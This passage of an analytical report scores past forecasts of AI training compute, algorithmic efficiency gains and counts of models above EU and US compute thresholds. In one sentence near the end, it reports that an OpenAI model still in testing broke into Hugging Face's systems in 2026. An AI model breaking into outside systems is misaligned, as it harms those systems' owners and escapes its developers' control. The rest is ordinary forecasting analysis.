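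The interim edition had also calculated that a 960-megawatt data center that a compute provider had recently bought could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. By 2026 the New Carlisle data center had a supply of about 1,100 megawatts.

A leading developer could also have afforded a run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. At the same cost per operation, the larger run would cost about $2 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

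Both official editions listed chips, capital and energy among the things that might interrupt the trend. By mid-2026, none of these made a single run of the projected size impossible. In early 2025, chips were so scarce that such a run would have meant giving up a great deal of other work, and by the time they were more plentiful, developers had found other good uses for them. The condition "if recent trends continue" covers this outcome, but a reader who looked only at the listed bottlenecks would not have expected it.

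### What 10,000x by 2030 would now take

The projected 10,000x increase over GPT-4 would mean a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. To reach that by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 4.5x a year from Grok 4's level, or 3.5x a year from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the baseline is Gemini 1.0 Ultra instead of GPT-4, the required rates are 5.6x and 4.4x a year.

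Training runs grew partly because developers ran them for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. This cannot continue indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Past a certain length, a developer would get a better model by starting later with better tools and finishing at the same time. Epoch estimates that length at about nine months and expects runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

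The rest of the growth has to come from more or faster chips. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. If runs also lengthen by 1.4x a year, training compute can grow about 4.6x a year, just above the rate needed starting from Grok 4. If runs don't lengthen, it can grow only 3.3x a year, slightly below the rate needed even when starting from the speculative figure. The largest sites could already handle far bigger runs than Grok 4's, so developers have some slack.

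Whether that slack is enough depends on future construction. A nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, at 35% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would need the equivalent of about 25 million H100s. That is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and about 17 times the size of Colossus 2. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, one will be big enough in spring 2029, about a year before a nine-month run would have to start. But Epoch expects the largest site by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, to have the computing power of only 3.7 million H100s, which implies growth of about 2.2x a year from now. At that rate, no single site would be large enough until mid-2030, too late for a nine-month run to finish by the end of the year. A developer could spread the run over several sites, at some loss of efficiency, or use 8-bit arithmetic and need about half as many chips.

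Epoch AI estimated in an earlier study that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The projected 2 × 10^29 is near the top of that range. The January 2025 edition also cited estimates that limits on moving data between chips would cap runs at between 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which is the projected size, and 10 million times.

Total AI chip production is growing more slowly than the projection requires. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A single training run can grow faster than total chip production for several years if its developer takes a larger share of the world's chips.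 There is room for this, since OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

That room may not last until 2030. In one of Epoch's illustrations, two leading companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years they have about 80% of the total, and after that they can grow only as fast as it does. Sustaining 4x annual growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

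A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be expensive but conceivable. It would cost about $200 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation. If chips keep delivering 49% more computation per dollar each year, as they have since 2023, the cost would fall to about $27 billion by 2030, roughly half of what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute this year.

If the largest training run at the end of 2027 is still the size of Grok 4, the growth needed to reach the target will rise from 4.5x to 7.4x a year.

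## Did training methods become more efficient at the projected rate?

Nobody can tell with much confidence, because later estimates of the efficiency gains differ widely. Both early official editions projected algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, alongside compute itself. In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* projected that by the end of 2026 training methods would use compute 3x to 20x more efficiently. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* projected a gain of roughly 27x by the same date. Depending on which later estimate is right, the 27x projection was anywhere from almost two years too fast to eight years too slow. The estimates that best match what officials were projecting put the error at less than two years, in either direction.

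### Where 3x, 20x and 27x came from

The interim edition based its projection on past efficiency growth of 1.5x to 3x a year. Over three years, those rates compound to about 3.4x and 27x, but the projection's upper bound was 20x. The projection may start from the publication date, since the two rates give about 3x and 18x between May 2024 and the end of 2026.

At 3x a year, a 27x gain takes three years, so the projection in the January 2025 edition must start from around the end of 2023, although the edition doesn't name a baseline. An official who read 27x as the gain still to come would have expected three times what was projected, because the two remaining years would give 9x.

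The low end of the interim range seems to come from fields other than language modeling. The edition reported that efficiency had risen tenfold every two to five years in image classification, game-playing and language modeling, which is 1.6x to 3.2x a year. Image classification was near the slow end. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. For language models, the edition gave a halving time of about eight months, which is 2.8x a year, or 23x over three years. The range of 3x to 20x therefore largely reflects differences between fields, and a reader interested in language models should have expected a figure near the top. The January 2025 edition dropped the low end and rounded 2.8x up to 3x, and the rounding raises the three-year figure from 23x to 27x.

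### How researchers measure efficiency

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2024 to train a model that scores 60% on a test, and in January 2026 another developer reaches 60% with 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for that score has fallen eightfold in two years. That is three halvings, or one every eight months, and training efficiency has grown about 2.8x a year (the square root of 8).

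Models rarely get identical scores, so researchers group models with similar scores and plot the lowest compute in each group against the date. These trend lines are often based on only a few models and can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate for a year, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

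The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the official halving time, did this with more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modeled each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, roughly as:

loss = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of training tokens and t is the date in years. The fit determines the other constants. If a and b are positive, a later model can reach the same loss with fewer adjustable numbers and less data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. For instance, if better methods made each adjustable number 1.2 times as useful every year and each token 2.3 times as useful, efficiency would grow by a factor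 of 1.2 × 2.3, or about 2.8, a year.

Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to gains of 1.8x to 6.3x a year, or about 6x to 256x over three years, so the study behind the official 27x was compatible with a wide range of outcomes. Ho's essay reports a later recalculation with updated data, which widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

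The February 2026 edition of the official report replaced the figure of 3x a year with a range of 2x to 6x, which matches the original interval in the 2024 study it cites. A range is a better way to report the result than a single figure, but this one isn't based on new evidence.

Ho and colleagues also warned that their method could not reliably measure progress over short periods, and that the effects of compute and training methods were hard to separate because both had improved together. Officials applied the result to three years, all later than the period covered by the study's data.

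### Faster and slower estimates

Later studies of existing models have mostly found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. Its main method gave an estimate of 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across families of models, and two other methods gave 10x and 20x. Parker Whitfill and two co-authors estimated 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x. Whitfill has also argued that the 2024 study may have overstated growth by a factor of up to nine, because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any date.

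The highest estimate, 60× per year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and averages the resulting slopes using subjective weights. The median slope is 16× per year.

MIRI's number describes how quickly a developer can catch up with a capability that somebody else has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because the follower can train a small model on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Distillation probably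 doesn't explain all of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12x more efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7x more efficient. The combined gain was about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year, which is less than the product of the two separate gains. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach reports a similar 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed.

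Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is lower than 3x. They did not test synthetic data or search for each year's best training recipe, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions. Their largest runs also used a millionth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, and some improvements may help only in larger runs.

Two other figures are consistent with the official rate but support it only weakly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derived about 3x a year from the falling price of running open models, which is a different quantity from training efficiency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year" in a 2025 remark quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but he called the figure a guess.

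### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap between small experiments and historical data in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the Transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM, an older design it replaced, to reach one level of performance, and 29x less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

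If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. The measured rate then depends heavily on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing models whose design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, only because the models get bigger, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

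This is a problem for the official projections because they took a growth rate measured largely across the move from LSTMs to Transformers and applied it to the models of 2023, which were already Transformers. The largest training runs also seem to have grown more slowly than expected, so gains that depend on scale would have come more slowly too.

There is little evidence for this theory, though. The experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude of compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

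### What the official figures left out

Neither official figure included gains from post-training. The interim edition noted that many post-training techniques had raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, but it did not add these gains to its projection.

The omission became more important when developers began to train models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models reduced the pre-training compute needed by roughly tenfold, as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. These models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which measures of training efficiency do not include.

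Developers publish too little about the compute they spend on post-training to show reliably how quickly it has become more efficient. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3x a year without explaining it. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though Ho suggested that this guess could easily change.

### The biological anchors forecast

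A well-known forecast from outside government underestimated progress in efficiency. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used "biological anchors", such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. Cotra then calculated when developers could afford that much, given bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The central estimate was around 2050.

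Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares this with a measured 200% a year, or 3x, and considers the gap the main reason the forecast now looks about twenty years too late. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures for compute and efficiency into a 2023 update of the model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

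Cotra had relied mainly on the 44-fold gain in image classification that the interim edition later reported, which works out to 1.7x a year. She lowered this to about 1.3x because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, and she expected slower progress on broader abilities. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the choice of image classifiers accounts for the rest. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

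Over six years, Cotra's rate of 30% a year gives a 4.8-fold gain, while 3x a year gives a 729-fold gain, which would take 25 years at her rate. But the 3x estimate is uncertain, and Patel and Han's rate would give only a 15-fold gain. Her assumption was too slow by every central estimate given above. It understated the six-year gain by a factor that could be as small as 3 or as large as 150, or larger if the fastest estimates are right.

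### Scoring the 27x

The table compares the January 2025 projection with the efficiency gain that each estimate implies over the three years from the end of 2023. Errors are converted to time using the projected growth rate of 3x a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Error of the projected 27x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs | 1.57x | 4x | 1.8 years too fast |
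| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | 9x | 1.0 years too fast |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 2.7x | 20x | 0.3 years too fast |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 216x | 1.9 years too slow |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10x | 1,000x | 3.3 years too slow |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 60x | 216,000x | 8.2 years too slow |

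None of these studies measured the period from 2024 to 2026 on its own, so every row is based on the assumption that an earlier rate continued. The first four rows are the fairest comparison because, like the official figure, they are about pre-training, but they do not show whether that figure was too high or too low. Only the first three results fall within the interim edition's range of 3x to 20x.

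This uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the official projections for compute and efficiency were met in combination. The projected increases of 100x in compute and 27x in efficiency multiply to a 2,700-fold increase in effective compute. The largest known training run used only 10 to 24 times the compute of the leading models of 2023, so efficiency would have had to rise between 110x and 270x to make up the difference. If efficiency rose 6x a year, effective compute came close to the projected level or reached it, but if efficiency rose 3x a year, effective compute was 4 to 10 times too low.

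The rate also affects how well a fixed compute threshold works. If a capability took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, three years of 3x annual efficiency gains would reduce that to about 4 × 10^23, far below the EU's threshold. Gains of 1.57x a year would reduce it only to 2.6 × 10^24. The January 2025 edition warned that policies based on monitoring training compute depend on this rate and that even the best estimates of it were highly uncertain, but it gave no range for its own 27x figure.

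## How many models crossed the legal compute thresholds?

By mid-2025, 33 known models had probably reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about as many as one forecast implied for that date. Forecasts for 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American rules, look too high so far. They were for 7 to 10 models by the end of 2025 and 24 to 30 by the end of 2026, but outsiders can identify two with some confidence and possibly four more. Developers disclose so little that the real number could be several times larger. The European Commission should know how many models have passed 10^25 FLOP, but it does not appear to have published a figure.

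### The thresholds and their current status

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. These duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable on August 2, 2026, when Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

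A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The number of models above the threshold therefore only approximates the number that the strictest rules cover.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 required export licenses for models above the same threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that this rule covered only models whose weights are not published. No publicly known model exceeded the threshold when the framework came out. The Trump administration has since withdrawn both measures.

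California's SB 53, a state law on the safety of the largest models, still uses the 10^26 threshold. The law counts compute from later retraining toward a model's total, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on how the law treats unreleased models.

### What officials expected

The clearest official number comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. It had better information than most forecasters because it had sent a mandatory survey that January to companies it believed were developing models above the thresholds.

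The estimate counts companies rather than models. It includes any company with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, even if it had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The department expected the paperwork to take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours per company if there were 15 companies and far more if there were only two or three.

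The department's estimate of zero to 15 companies was wide enough that it was unlikely to be wrong. It described September 2024, when no model was publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. For later years, the department wrote only that the number of companies would rise and that updates to the threshold might limit the increase. Even now, the six models that outsiders can name as possibly above the threshold come from only three companies, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

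The department also wrote that 10^26 FLOP exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI. The cited source, *Tracking large scale AI models*, projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if training compute kept growing 4x a year. The first model known to pass it was Grok-3 in February 2025, so the projection was early by less than two months.

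The European Commission does not appear to have published a numerical estimate for the EU's threshold, but it wrote in a Q&A on the Act that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk and that this could change. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named five companies whose models the rules would cover: Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. "A handful" was a little low, since by then 12 companies had models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP, or eight without the Chinese and Saudi developers, which may not offer theirs in Europe.

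The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study on the threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds*, which does not represent the Commission's position. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argued in it that 10^25 FLOP would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, partly based on how many models it captured. The European Commission (2025) presented the collection containing this study as groundwork for applying the Act.

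### Dividing up the world's compute

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total AI compute and divided it among models. They had two estimates of this total's annual growth: 6.3x, from past training runs, and 3.4x, from another researcher's analysis of chip supply and use. They gave the slower estimate three times the weight of the faster one, which yields 4.1x. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

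Converting that training budget into a number of models requires two more assumptions. The first is the share of the year's budget that goes to the largest run. In past years this share had mostly been between 10% and 50%, and Kumar and Manning sampled values mainly between 5% and 50%. The second is how the rest is divided among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, the models in each tenfold size range had together used about ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the budget.

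A simplified calculation shows how this produces a count. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of the budget, near the middle of the assumed range. If the sizes of the models in the top tenfold band are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses 39% as much compute as the largest. The number of models in the band is then:

0.90 / (0.39 × 0.16) ≈ 14

The full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16 new models a year in this band. The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of the budget. There would be about five models in the top band if that run took half the budget, and about 46 if it took 5%.

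The next band down receives a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so it contains about as many models as the band above. The number of new models above a fixed threshold therefore depends on how far the largest run exceeds it. About 14 new models a year exceed the threshold when the largest run is ten times the threshold, and about 28 do when it is 100 times the threshold. This is why Kumar and Manning expected each year to add more models than the last.

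The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 runs of the simulation, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, every observed count fell within its 90% range. They called this considerable evidence that the ranges would hold in future, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The end of 2024 is a fairer check, because they left it out of the main fit due to incomplete data. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the database listed 24. This test was not fully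 independent either, since they had set the size of the 2024 model run to match the largest model in the database.

### Starting from the largest run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, works in the opposite direction, first projecting the largest training run by multiplying the developer's hardware spending, the computation per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year and its hardware costs $200 billion by 2030.

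Epoch then estimates how much training compute the other models will use relative to the largest. It starts with the distribution from 2010 to 2024, when a few models were near the top and many were far smaller, and adjusts it for the number of models expected to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It also projects how many notable models developers will release each year. In the median scenario, that number grows 18% a year and reaches 162 in 2030. Epoch draws that many models from the projected distribution and counts those above a given threshold.

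The median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch also tried two plausible extremes:

| Scenario | Largest hardware cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
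| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

Because this method does not start with a total budget, it can project more training than the world could power. Epoch found that its first median and aggressive scenarios needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so it reduced the assumed spending in both. Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by fixing the total budget first, but they have to guess what share of it goes to training.

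The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and about 30. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models and assume that patterns from the early 2020s would continue, including the gradual spread of large-scale training to more developers.

### Counting the models

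Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP is the most careful public count. Epoch compiled it by reviewing recent releases from the developers with the most hardware, the top models on several leaderboards, and the most downloaded open models. The table sorts the list's 33 models by release date and by Epoch's confidence in each estimate. It also includes the models outside the list whose training compute others have estimated to be near or above 10^26 FLOP.

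| Released | 10^25: high precision | 10^25: low precision | 10^25: speculative | Running total | 10^26: firm | 10^26: speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | None | None |
| 2024 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 21 | None | None |
| January to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 33 | Grok-3 | Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 |
| July to December 2025 | No full count | No full count | No full count | Unknown | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
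| 2026 | No full count | No full count | No full count | Unknown | None | Claude Mythos |

The running total for 2024 is three below the 24 that Kumar and Manning found. Epoch may have revised some estimates, and some models are hard to date. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April, and the table uses the release date. The table also lists Llama 4 Behemoth in the first half of 2025, although Meta was still training it.

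The evidence for the speculative entries above the 10^26 FLOP threshold varies in quality. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 exceeds the threshold only on the higher of Epoch's two estimates. GPT-5, at about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, is almost exactly at the threshold. The figure for Claude Mythos is an outside researcher's guess.

Even the firmer entries for 10^25 FLOP are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a "Confident" estimate in its database is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of 30. If "high precision" on the list means the same as "Confident", only Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 are clearly above the threshold, and Grok-2 is borderline. Inflection-2's developer reported exactly 10^25 FLOP, but the Act requires more than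 that, so a rounded figure doesn't show whether the model qualifies. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

No later count seems to exist. In late November 2026 the list still had the same 33 models. It didn't include Grok 4, which had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary. The database behind the list had grown from over 3,000 models of all sizes in September 2025 to over 3,700. Companies were still releasing new models, but hardly anyone outside those companies could say how much compute the models had used.

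The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*), but no such list appears to be public. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026. They went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu, and the Commission has not published the full list of recipients.

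The AI Office also oversees general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, so the 30-odd companies can't be taken as a count of developers above that threshold. Still, the first letters contained questions about systemic risk, which suggests that the office was looking at far more than a handful of companies.

### Scoring the forecasts

For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, mid-2025 is the only date with both a forecast and a good count. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch's list has 33. Without its speculative entries, the list has 23, which matches the forecast's median for the end of 2024. The forecast was close, but it was easy to make because about 30 such models were already known when it came out in April.

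Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the rate of new qualifying models during 2024 at roughly two a month, though the current list works out at 1.4. At 1.4 a month from July 2025 onward, the total would reach about 59 by the end of 2026. At two a month, the rate on the list for the first half of 2025, it would reach 69. Both totals are within the forecast range of 51 to 119 for the end of 2026 but below the median of 77. Both are extrapolations, so they can't confirm the forecast.

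The table scores the forecasts on the assumption that outsiders can name every model that counts. The error in time is the gap between the date being scored and the date when the forecast total reached the number of named models. Because the forecast totals do not grow at a constant rate, the second date is read from the forecast itself, using straight lines between the year-end totals.

| Forecast | Quantity and date | Median (range) | Named models | Error if no others exist |
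|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25, mid-2025 | 34 | 23 to 33 | 0 to 6 months too fast |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 2 to 5 | 3 to 9 months too fast |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26, start of 2026 | 10 | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10 months too fast |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 to 6 | 1.1 to 1.7 years too fast |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26, start of 2027 | 30 (10 to 80) | 2 to 6 | 1.4 to 1.8 years too fast |

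The last two rows almost certainly overstate the error. They would mean that at most one model passed 10^26 FLOP in 2026, when a leading developer could easily complete a run of that size. Such a run takes about 37,000 H100s running for three months at 35% of peak speed, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI kept those chips running through 2026 and used 5% of the compute for final training runs, it could complete nine runs of 10^26 FLOP. It may well have chosen fewer and larger runs, but a total of 20 or 30 runs of at least that size across all developers is quite possible.

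The forecasts for the end of 2026 could therefore be anywhere from accurate to nearly two years too fast, and it is hard to rule out that they were too slow. The 2025 figures are somewhat more informative because outsiders still had decent estimates for the first half of that year. Both forecasts appear to have been a few months too fast for 2025, though several undisclosed models would erase the difference.

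The size of the largest run does not explain the apparent shortfall in 2025. Grok-3 used 4.6 times the threshold, which is about two-thirds of a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. With 15 models per band, Kumar and Manning's method would put about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP that year, more than their median of 7. Outsiders can name two to five. Either few developers besides xAI trained models at that scale in 2025, or several did so without disclosing it.

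### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for 2025 was 14, with a range of 7 to 25. In the first half of the year, five models on Epoch's list had compute estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3's, and another five had no estimate but might qualify. That gives 5 to 10 models in six months, which is consistent with the forecast.

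Erben and colleagues advise regulators to follow 10 to 20 models. A threshold that moves with the size of the largest training run, which they mention as an option, could keep the number of models steadier than a fixed threshold would. In mid-2025, the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured 33 models, while the 10^26 FLOP they propose would have captured one to three. However, a moving threshold requires someone to know the size of the largest run, and developers have mostly stopped publishing it.

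### How counting rules change the number

Between 11 and 55 models were above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, depending on what counts as a model and how much evidence is required. The table starts from Epoch's count of 33 and changes one counting rule at a time, except in the last row.

| Rule | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Epoch's list as published | 33 |
| Add the 22 models that Epoch cannot rule out | 55 |
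| Leave out Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training | 32 |
| Count o1 and o3 as versions of earlier models | 31 |
| Leave out the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 | 30 |
| Leave out Chinese and Saudi developers | 28 |
| Leave out estimates below 2 × 10^25 | 24 |
| Leave out speculative entries | 23 |
| Apply all of these exclusions together | 11 |

Video generators may not count, because the Act covers only general-purpose AI and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether such models qualify. The EU also regulates only models available on its market. The Commission declined to say which model versions were available there when a journalist asked in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Kumar and Manning also noted that the Act might not apply to models released before August 2025, which include everything on Epoch's list except Llama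 4 Behemoth.

Deciding whether to count versions of a model separately is harder. In its forecast, Epoch counts one model per training run, so DeepSeek-R1 does not count separately from DeepSeek-V3, the model its developer built it from. Epoch does not apply this rule strictly in its list, where it includes o1 and o3 but notes that OpenAI probably built them on an existing model. The same question arises at 10^26 FLOP, where the number of firm cases drops from two to one if xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's pre-training.

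The Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a similar approach to Epoch's forecast, treating everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Kumar and Manning had worried that companies adapting other developers' models would push the number of regulated models above their forecast, and the one-third rule makes that much less likely.

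Epoch's forecast covers only models that are notable for their performance, influence, use or cost, and it leaves out more models at thresholds further below the largest training run. Of at least 324 models thought to exceed 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, only 156 were notable. The 10^25 threshold was still close to the largest runs then, so the forecast would have left out few models above it. As the largest runs grow, more ordinary models will pass that threshold, and forecasts of notable models will miss more of them.

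Rules also differ on which computation to include. The AI Act counts computation meant to improve a model before release, explicitly including the generation of synthetic data, and the Commission's guidelines do the same. Erben and colleagues prefer to exclude synthetic data generation because developers can reuse the data for many models and an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. They would also exclude discarded experiments. A small model trained mostly on a larger model's output could be above the threshold under the Act's approach but far below it under theirs.

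Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one, their compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach the American threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, although they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, and it specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one operation would report half the total. Halving the totals would move nine of the 33 models on Epoch's list below 10^25 FLOP.

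Some of the largest models may never enter these counts. The EU's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu points out that OpenAI was still testing the model that broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Such a model would not clearly count toward the EU's total until its developer released it, however much compute it used.

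## Did training data run out when projected?

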